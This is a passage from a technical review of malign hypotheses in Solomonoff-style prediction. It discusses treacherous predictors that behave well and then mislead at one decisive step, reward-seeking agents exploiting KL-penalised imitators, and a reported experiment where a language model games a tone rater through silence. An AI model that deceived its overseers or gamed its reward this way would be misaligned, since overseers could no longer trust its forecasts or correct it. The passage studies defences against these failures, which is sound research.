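Christiano responded to the announcement with a hard case. There are N equally weighted hypotheses and N decisions, and at each decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At all but one of the decisions, that hypothesis is false and following the others would be correct. At the remaining decision, it is the intended hypothesis, and following the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the intended hypothesis's prior weight, while the bound on Solomonoff induction's total loss grows only like log2(1/w). Christiano thought w was probably below 2^-(10^14).

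Cohen found the case unrealistic for early learning. A single paragraph of text would refute at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth. The slow phase begins only when the remaining rivals can all predict well and make errors at chosen times. By then, the weight of those rivals relative to the truth matters, rather than w.

Kosoy made this precise with a simpler algorithm for yes-or-no predictions, in which every hypothesis is deterministic. The intended hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the malign ones together have at most ε. The algorithm discards any hypothesis with weight below δ. If the surviving hypotheses that predict one answer outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, it gives the answer with more weight, since removing every malign hypothesis would not change which side is ahead. It also answers if all the survivors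 agree, and otherwise it asks.

When the algorithm asks, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the answer eliminates about half of what is left. After about log2(1/ε) questions, the total remaining weight is down to around ε. From then on, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ, so there can be at most about ε/δ more. Suppose the intended hypothesis has a weight of 2^-1000, as in the earlier examples:

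| Malign weight divided by intended weight | Questions in the worst case | Time at a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | About 2,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2^20 | About 1 million | 1 day |
| 2^30 | About 1 billion | 3 years |
| 2^100 | About 10^30 | 3 × 10^21 years |

Christiano accepted the algorithm but gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would defeat it. He argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Kosoy first replied that such a ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI. She withdrew this reply once she agreed that shorter bridge rules could explain the gap.

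Cohen's best guess was that the gap favors the intended hypothesis. He reasoned, as in the argument about the smallest circuit, that removing the part of a treacherous model that decides whether to report the truth should leave a shorter program. Christiano answered that a program can generate one of its parts as it runs, and that part can be longer than the whole program. He added that if Cohen were right, the simplest model would already be safe and nobody would need to ask any questions.

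Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how often the worst case would occur. One malign hypothesis with a billion times the intended weight takes a single question to eliminate. A billion questions are necessary only if that weight is spread over a billion hypotheses that err at different times. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same few important moments. Wearing out the person who answers would help the malign hypotheses as a group, but the first to err would be eliminated and gain nothing. Christiano replied with a case in which people will answer only a billion questions and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. At least one of the two billion best opportunities to err must then have at most a one-half chance of triggering a question. Christiano seems right if the number of questions is limited. Cohen's algorithm sets no such limit. A false prediction triggers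 a question however many came before, so the imitator is safe for as long as people are willing to answer.

A confidence threshold can therefore work at Christiano's tolerable lead of about 30 bits, but only just. The intended hypothesis then has about a billionth of the total weight. To keep the risk of losing it below 1%, α must be about 2^-37, which gives a veto even to hypotheses with less than a hundred-billionth of the weight. At a lead of 100 bits, α would have to be about 2^-107. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes estimating the probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of an instruction and rejecting actions that are dangerous under some of them. Averaging across interpretations can't replace a veto, because an interpretation that correctly predicts disaster but trails by 30 bits raises the estimate by only one part in a billion.

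### Running many hypotheses, and stopping together

Cohen's imitator may keep up to 1/α policies, which is more than 100 billion when α is 2^-37. Christiano expects efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network seems to do, so consulting the rest could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy doubted that an efficient method would have to run them all, because a malign hypothesis is an efficient program that somehow keeps track of both the truth and its own false alternative, and perhaps a good predictor could too. Christiano pointed out that the malign program may only be comparing a short list of possibilities, whereas the predictor has to search widely enough to find the truth.

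Several networks could be trained and their answers compared, but Evan Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors. Cohen agreed, and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy suggested training a single network on huge numbers of artificial worlds, with a reward for accurate predictions and a smaller one for declining to predict. If the real world resembled a random draw from the same collection, the network couldn't detect when training had ended. Hubinger thought that any system useful enough to compete would learn enough about the real world to detect it.

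*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical relative of these methods, which also works with a handful of models. It addresses dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. The algorithm draws a candidate output from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. With three models and s = 2, the algorithm always accepts a candidate to which all three give the same probability. If the model that produced the candidate gives it a thousand times the probability that each of the others does, the algorithm accepts it only about 0.3% of the time. After R rejections, the algorithm returns no answer.

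Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. But harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm rarely answers. The guarantee also depends on there being safe models among the k. If the models were drawn from a posterior in which malign hypotheses outweighed the intended one by 2^30 to 1, all k would almost certainly be malign.

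Asking a human also takes time, which some situations don't allow. Christiano worried that many systems built this way might all stop at once. This would be worse if Cohen is right that malign hypotheses would mispredict at the same important moments. There would be fewer questions, but power stations, hospitals and vehicles would be waiting for human answers when delay does the most harm. Kosoy's answer was to start with a single AI project that researches how to organise a world with trillions of robots, instead of starting with the robots. She also noted that comparing outputs doesn't protect against a hypothesis that causes damage through the physical side effects of computing it.

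### When an optimiser starts from an imitator

An imitator can't do much better than the person it copies. A common way to build a more capable system is to train an imitator to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from what the original imitator would do. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the trained agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent rather than the imitator had chosen them. If the agent always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1024, the KL divergence is 10 bits.

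Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty gives weak protection if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In the pharmacy example, the weighted vote assigns a 67.5% probability to filling the dangerous prescription. An agent rewarded for every prescription it fills can therefore fill this one with certainty and incur a penalty of 0.57 bits. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the pharmacist, who would never fill the prescription.

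Their main theorem needs no malign hypothesis at all. It assumes an imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the start of the year 2030.
2. For every hypothesis about the trusted person, there is a copy that behaves identically until the event and pursues reward almost optimally afterwards.
3. The copy is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward, a number that sets the target, and a short fixed piece of code.
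4. No data from before the event can distinguish the copies from the originals, so the copies keep a share of at least 2^-Δ of the imitator's weight.
5. After the event, the agent can pursue reward for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ bits.

Such copies hardly affect a pure predictor. If Δ is 50, an imitator left to itself would switch to reward-seeking about once in 10^15 cases. But an agent that searches for reward can find this possibility and make it certain, and the 50-bit penalty applies only once, however long the agent runs. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires doing something people don't want.

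Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild form of this in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher was rewarded when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the rating program reliably scored as neutral, worth half marks. The first few silences used up most of the allowed divergence. After that, silence was the predictable continuation, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

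GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging pairs of conversations, preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence. So the agent had probably moved much further from real teachers than from the model of them. Making the conversations longer under the same total budget didn't make the silences less frequent, and with 20 nats it made them more frequent. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can switch an imitator to simple, inhuman behavior within a small budget. It doesn't test whether the best way to earn reward is generally simple, and the model was too weak to do anything more harmful than be rude.

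### Pessimistic prediction

The proposed remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator from 2021 instead of the weighted vote. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. As long as the true policy is among those kept, this is never higher than the person's own probability, so an agent that stays within b bits of the cautious imitator also stays within b bits of the person. In the pharmacy example, filling the dangerous prescription would carry an infinite penalty. The agent may then have no action that stays within b bits, in which case it must ask for help. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator, and were reluctant to endorse a set of trained networks as a substitute where catastrophe is possible. The method also still needs a small enough α, so it still depends on the ratio of malign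 to intended weight.

Pessimism about rewards is easier to implement and has some experimental support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models with and without the KL penalty. With an ordinary learned reward, removing the penalty made the results much worse, because the models exploited errors in the reward. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the language models did better without the penalty.

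*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes making the whole agent pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of -L, where L is large, so an agent used to high rewards has little to gain and much to lose from a novel plan. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving -L forever is enough to lower the expected reward to -1, at which point a mentor takes over. This resembles the threat of hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here the threat discourages novelty and mentors do the exploring.

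Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The copying argument from the 2024 paper suggests why the second result holds. Every hypothesis has a slightly longer copy in which some simple, unprecedented event leads to -L forever. Malign hypotheses have such copies too, so this protection does not seem to depend on the ratio that limits the other methods.

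It also has limits. If a copy has a share of 2^-30, L must be about two billion for the threat to matter, and the bound on how much the agent loses while learning contains terms that grow with the square and the cube of L. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, less and less often but for longer each time. If future rewards are discounted by a typical 1% per step, mentors would still be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. The theorem covers only events that a short program can recognise. The first dangerous prescription may look much like thousands of safe ones, and a program that tells them apart might have to be long.

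## Replacing the ideal

All the repairs so far keep Solomonoff's picture of prediction and change one part of it, such as the weights or the way a user acts on the forecasts. Some researchers think the picture itself is wrong. It assumes a predictor that is outside the world it predicts, has unlimited computation, and considers only hypotheses that account for every bit of the data. No real predictor can meet these conditions. On this view, the false assumptions cause the problem of malign hypotheses, and a theory that dropped those assumptions might not need a separate fix.

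John Wentworth reached this position through his large-data argument. He expects that a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would also remove the problem of malign agents. He suggested infra-Bayesianism might be such a theory, though he hadn't studied it enough to be confident. He also said he didn't know whether Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to logical inductors in a form that handles self-reference better.

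Christiano doubted this, because the agents need only an important decision that gets no feedback and a way to recognise it. He added that someone who only used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior could face a similar problem, even in a computable universe.

Several of the proposed replacements come with theorems, so we can check how much of the problem each one removes. The test case is a hypothesis with its own aims that predicts well for years and then makes a misleading prediction at one decisive step.

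### Logical induction

Solomonoff induction assumes that the reasoner knows what every program will output. Ordinary probability theory makes a similar assumption, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops this requirement. Its reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and refines the probabilities as it computes for longer.

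"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning by analogy with a market. The probability of a statement is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far, and each must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that deduction hasn't yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits.

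Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and deduction proves the statement on day 20. A trader buys one share every day. By day 19 it has spent $9.50 on shares that deduction hasn't yet ruled out being worthless. From day 20 on, each share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents forever.

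Traders can also profit from statements that deduction never settles. Suppose deduction proves that at least one of two statements is true but never proves either one. Ten shares of each are then worth at least $10 together, so a trader who bought them at 20 and 30 cents a share, for $5 in total, gains at least $5.

For any process of deduction, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm includes more traders from a list of all the efficient ones and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader would make almost no trades. This is difficult when a statement's truth depends on its price, as with "my price is below 50 cents". Traders should buy at 49 cents, when the statement is true, and sell at 50 cents, when it is false. If they could switch abruptly between buying and selling,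 no price would be stable. The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

Logical induction can deal with forecasts that defeat themselves. In the earlier example, a government prevented a fuel shortage whenever the published probability of one was above one half. A logical inductor's probabilities for statements of this kind approach one half. It still loses about one bit each month, as any computable predictor must on its own diagonal sequence, according to Putnam's argument. But a trader could profit from the pattern only by responding to the price with unlimited precision, which is impossible because trades must vary continuously with prices. Logical induction has a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's method, since it competes only with efficient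 traders, but it is computable.

To compare the two methods directly, add symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let each stand for one observed bit. The price of "the first bits are x" settles down in the long run, and its limit defines a probability P∞(x). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C with

P∞(x) > C × M(x) for every string x.

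So P∞ dominates M, just as M dominates every computable distribution, but M does not dominate P∞. This is because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of completing the axioms of arithmetic so that every statement is decided, while M gives that set probability zero. If M gave it positive probability, a universal machine fed random bits would have some chance of printing such a completion, and logicians have proved that this chance is zero.

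In the limit, then, logical induction is the stronger predictor, but the same theorem shows that malign hypotheses keep some weight in it. M includes the 970-bit rival from the first section's example, so P∞ gives that rival's predictions a weight of at least C × 2^-970, and those of the 1,000-bit intended hypothesis at least C × 2^-1000. These are lower bounds, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the odds between the two are better or worse than under M.

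Before the limit, a malign hypothesis would take the form of a trader. The restriction to polynomial time doesn't exclude it, because any polynomial is allowed. If a universe takes 2^120 steps to compute, a trader that is allowed n^4 steps on day n can't finish computing it until about day 2^30, or roughly day one billion, but can do so every day after that. Agents in that universe could trade honestly and grow rich on statements that deduction soon settles, then spend their wealth on moving the price of one statement that matters to a user. They lose the money only if deduction or observation later settles that statement. A logical inductor is also the kind of reasoner Christiano had in mind when he spoke of estimating the universal prior mathematically. If a user estimates M's predictions with a logical inductor and the estimates are good, they will reflect whatever influence the agents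 have over M.

One theorem limits how far such a trader could go. If no proof ever settles a statement, its price can't tend to 0 or to $1. If it tended to 0, another trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share once the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. That trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares that might all pay, having risked only $1. But the guaranteed minimum price is only about C × 2^-κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the statement. With κ at 100, the factor 2^-κ is about 10^-30, so a wrong forecast can remain almost certain.

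Another theorem shows that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the market would still satisfy the definition. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error to about K(μ) bits, but the logical induction criterion has no such limit. Wentworth's guarantee therefore carries over to statements about the predictor itself, but in a weaker form that allows any error on any particular day, which is a problem for anyone with a single important question.

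Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, take the opposite approach. They keep the unlimited computation and Bayesian updating but enlarge the class of hypotheses to include the predictor.

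A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and answers whether T prints a 1 on x with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which prevents contradictions. For example, T could query whether it will print a 1 with probability above one half, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, as would always answering no, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin. T then prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed.

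With such an oracle, a program can find any other program's probabilities by repeated halving. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and 20 queries narrow the probability to within about one in a million. A program can therefore average the predictions of all programs that use the oracle, weighted by a prior. The averaging program also uses the oracle, so it is one of the programs being averaged and has positive weight in the prior.

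Game theorists had wanted something like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, and approach an equilibrium, if each gives positive prior probability to what the others will actually do. Small classes of strategies can meet this condition. For example, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might consider only strategies that cooperate until some round t and that defect for ever once anyone has defected. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, at least one of them is a best reply. For richer classes, the best reply is usually outside the class, and adding it changes the other players' best replies.

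Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a class that contains every computable strategy along with the best replies to beliefs about the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, return to this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They say that the 2016 version didn't state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly, and they supply one. Their main theorem covers players who don't even know the rules of the game. Each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1.

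The 2016 paper proved that one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the oracle's behavior, although nobody can compute how close the current estimate is. The predictions of ordinary Solomonoff induction are also limit-computable, so a predictor can belong to its own class without becoming harder to approximate in this sense. Wyeth and Hutter point out that researchers haven't shown a result as good for AIXI, which may be harder to compute. They call the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they consider it seriously limited because it still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat an agent that improves itself.

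The hostile hypotheses survive, because the new class contains every computable distribution and so includes every universe that worried Christiano. The agents may even be better placed. Nostalgebraist objected that agents inside programs can't compute the prior they want to influence. But agents inside a program that uses the oracle can ask it about the predictor directly and learn the predictor's forecasts to as many decimal places as they like. The exception, as one of his readers pointed out, is a message that would contradict its own forecast.

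Christiano's doubt seems justified here. The theorems restore convergence in worlds that contain the predictor, which was the gap Wentworth had identified, but a predictor that converges can still make a confident error at one decisive step. A defender of Wentworth could correctly reply that being embedded involves more than belonging to one's own hypothesis class, since the theory assumes that a reflective predictor's hardware can't overheat or break. But it is hard to see how modeling such failures would expose a false forecast that nobody checks.

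### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

When a program runs for ever without printing anything, its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the oracle assigns the missing part to either symbol arbitrarily. Programs that never produce an answer can therefore affect the prediction, to a degree unrelated to how simple the answer is. Meulemans and colleagues designed a different oracle to avoid this. It answers questions about the weighted average over all programs rather than any one program, and they call the resulting predictor the *reflective universal inductor*.

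| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Will program T print a 1 with probability above p? | Given the record, does the average over all programs put the next bit's probability of being 1 above p? |
| Programs that never answer | Their missing probability goes to 0 or 1 | Their missing probability counts for nothing |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
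| Oracle questions for each bit of output | Unlimited | A limit that the program sets before it asks any |
| How far ahead agents can plan optimally | Without limit | A finite number of steps |

The average includes programs that consult the oracle, whose answers depend on the average, so it isn't obvious that any such predictor exists. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, including the Solomonoff prior over programs that use the oracle. They also prove that its predictions converge to the truth, with probability 1, in every universe that such a program can generate. They don't know whether a given prior determines only one such predictor.

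Agents built on it predict their own actions as well as what they observe, so an agent's choice becomes evidence about anything that works the same way it does. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because defection earns a higher score whatever the other copy does. But an agent that is 90% sure the other copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

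The Solomonoff prior encourages this kind of reasoning. In a made-up example, the shortest program for an agent takes 500 bits and the shortest program for the rest of its world takes 600. A prior that treated the two as independent would give the pair the weight of a 1,100-bit program. But if the world contains another agent much like the first, a single program can include their shared code once and might describe everything in 650 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, on any universal machine, the prior weight of an agent and its world together can exceed the product of their separate weights by an arbitrarily large factor.

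They hope such agents can serve as a gold standard for several learners in one world. But the design does very little to counter malign hypotheses. It still prefers short programs, so a universe with agents and a convenient output channel keeps any advantage it had. The preference for shared code doesn't clearly help either, because simulators who run copies of the predictor also live in a world that shares code with it.

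Treating one's own actions as evidence may create a new weakness. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, an agent stayed obedient because it believed that disobedience would lead to hell, and it never tested that belief. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' coupled beliefs could make this kind of trap worse.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In Solomonoff induction and the oracle-based theories, every hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020 onwards, drops this requirement because no hypothesis that fits inside a predictor can describe a world much larger than the predictor.

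An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It specifies that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, but not where. One such hypothesis is "every second bit repeats the one before, and the other bits can be anything". Lattimore and colleagues showed that plain Solomonoff induction can fail on this kind of data, since the other bits may follow no computable rule. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis needs no theory of the other bits because it contains every distribution that obeys the repetition rule, including incomputable ones.

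A set of distributions can give an action several expected values, so the agent uses the lowest. Kosoy and Appel picture an adversary called Murphy, who picks whichever distribution in the set is worst for the agent's policy. Suppose a fuel depot manager's hypothesis puts the probability of a shortage between 20% and 60%. Storing fuel is worth 5 whatever happens. Not storing it is worth 10 without a shortage and 0 with one.

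| | Storing | Not storing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage has a 20% probability | 5 | 8 |
| Shortage has a 40% probability | 5 | 6 |
| Shortage has a 60% probability | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case | 5 | 4 |

A Bayesian who used the midpoint of 40% would not store fuel, but the infra-Bayesian manager would. With several hypotheses, the manager takes the worst-case value under each and averages these values by prior weight. Suppose a second hypothesis, with the same weight as the first, puts the probability of a shortage at exactly 10%. Not storing is then worth half of 4 plus half of 9, or 6.5, so the manager does not store fuel.

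If the agent updated every distribution in the set by Bayes's rule, an observation could change which distribution is the worst case, and the agent might abandon a plan that it had been right to adopt. Kosoy and Appel therefore record, with each distribution, the probability it assigned to the observations so far and the expected value it assigned to the histories that didn't happen. With this information, the plan that was best at the start remains best.

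The theory can also represent worlds that depend on a prediction of the agent's behavior. The hypothesis includes one possible world for each policy that a predictor might expect. If the agent acts against the prediction in one of these worlds, it receives an imaginary infinite reward. Murphy picks the world that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one in which the prediction is wrong.

The main guarantee applies when the true world lies in one of the sets and the hypotheses are learnable, which roughly means that no early mistake is fatal. A patient enough agent will then eventually earn about as much reward as the best policy could be sure of earning against that set, even if the true world is far too complicated for the agent to describe.

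A vague hypothesis, however, guarantees little. If the manager's first hypothesis is correct, the guarantee is only 5, even when the real probability of a shortage is 20% and leaving the tank empty would have earned 8. Solomonoff's theorem compares a predictor with the best hypothesis for the actual data, whereas this guarantee compares the agent with what is achievable in the worst case.

Allowing incomplete hypotheses doesn't by itself exclude malign ones. A hypothesis in the new class can be a set with only one member, so the class could include any malign program with about the same weight as before. The intended hypothesis may become shorter because it can leave out details that don't matter, but a hypothesis about simulators may become shorter for the same reason. Kosoy's claim to have reduced the problem depends on a further change.

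### Physics without bridge rules

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, removes the observer's special place in a hypothesis. A Solomonoff hypothesis must produce a stream of observations, so it needs a bridge rule. A physicalist hypothesis combines a description of a universe, from no particular point of view, with beliefs about what various programs output. A mathematical procedure called the bridge transform uses only these two things to determine which programs are running in that universe.

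Roughly, a program is running if a different output would have meant different physical facts. Suppose a hypothesis says that a lamp is lit exactly when some program outputs 1. The lamp's state then depends on the program's output, so the program is running somewhere. If the lamp would be lit regardless, and nothing else depends on the output, the program isn't running. The agent finds itself by asking where its source code is running and what input that code receives. Its goals also refer to which programs run and what they output, rather than to a private stream of rewards.

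In the hypothetical comparison of bridge rules, the rival was ahead only because its rule was shorter. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule, so the rival falls 150 bits behind, as it would if Kosoy's two-part prior worked as intended.

Kosoy claims that this removes the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage but not the hypotheses themselves. Without the bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and she asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true hypothesis doesn't. Any remaining advantage might then be small enough for a confidence threshold to handle.

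Christiano argues against treating this as a solution. He says the change has little to do with the kind of embeddedness Wentworth had in mind, because it doesn't address the cases in which Solomonoff induction fails to converge. So even if Kosoy is right, her theory doesn't support Wentworth's explanation of where the danger comes from. He also thinks the agents would keep the advantage of the anthropic update, unless the AI chose its actions by their effects on what it values.

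Kosoy replied that her theory more or less does this already. A physicalist agent uses a formula to score whole policies and chooses one as if it had not yet seen any evidence, so it has no expectations about its own future experiences. Christiano found any approach of that type acceptable, but he wasn't sure he had understood how her agent differs from an ordinary one that judges policies by their consequences. If he is right, much of the benefit comes from choosing policies by their consequences, and a designer might get that benefit without the rest of the theory.

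Much of this remains unproved. When Kosoy suggested that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, she had neither a proof nor a precise statement of the theorem. Nobody has calculated how far behind a malign hypothesis would fall on any actual machine.

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Its mathematics requires that running an additional program never makes things worse by the agent's standards, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. An agent could value the existence of happy minds, but it couldn't prefer that a suffering mind not exist. Most people do have preferences of the second kind, so the restriction is a serious drawback in a theory meant to help AI systems serve human values.

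### The old ideal as a benchmark

Hutter and Wyeth have also worked on replacements, but they prefer to stay close to the original. They write that AIXI is meant to be a formal gold standard with almost no parameters to choose. They set infra-Bayesian physicalism aside as a more extreme departure and ask what happens under the smallest change that puts the agent inside its own model.

Their comments on another proposal suggest why. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that is only a collection of bits inside the computation of the universe, which can overwrite those bits at any time. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. An idealisation is useful for what one can prove from it, and one can prove less with fewer assumptions. For example, when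 Wyeth and Hutter removed the boundary between an agent and its environment in the most direct way, they could no longer guarantee that the agent would learn even a trivial environment under hostile actions. They conclude that the difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately.

Solomonoff induction has also had practical uses. Garrabrant and colleagues note that its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, where it often works well. They offer logical induction as a similar ideal for reasoning about mathematics and hope it will be useful in the same indirect way.

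The replacements rely on the old ideal too. The theorem that P∞ dominates M uses M as the standard of comparison. Meulemans and colleagues give their inductor a Solomonoff prior and count its closeness to Solomonoff induction as a merit. Solomonoff induction is also much simpler to state. The definition of M fits on one line, and choosing a machine determines which function it defines. By contrast, the definition of a reflective oracle needs a proof that such an oracle exists, and more than one oracle can satisfy it.

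Sterkenburg's objection still applies, because the choice of machine determines which ideal a user compares methods with. This may be tolerable when measuring how much a predictor learns from long records, since any two machines differ by a fixed number of bits. But the benchmark is unsuitable for deciding whether to trust one important forecast, because a predictor could match it exactly and, like the benchmark, give more weight to the rival hypothesis at the decisive step.

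Logical induction and the oracle-based theories offer no better standard on that question, however, because their theorems also concern the long run. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the only replacement that directly addresses the odds between the intended hypothesis and its malign rivals, but nobody has yet proved how it affects those odds.
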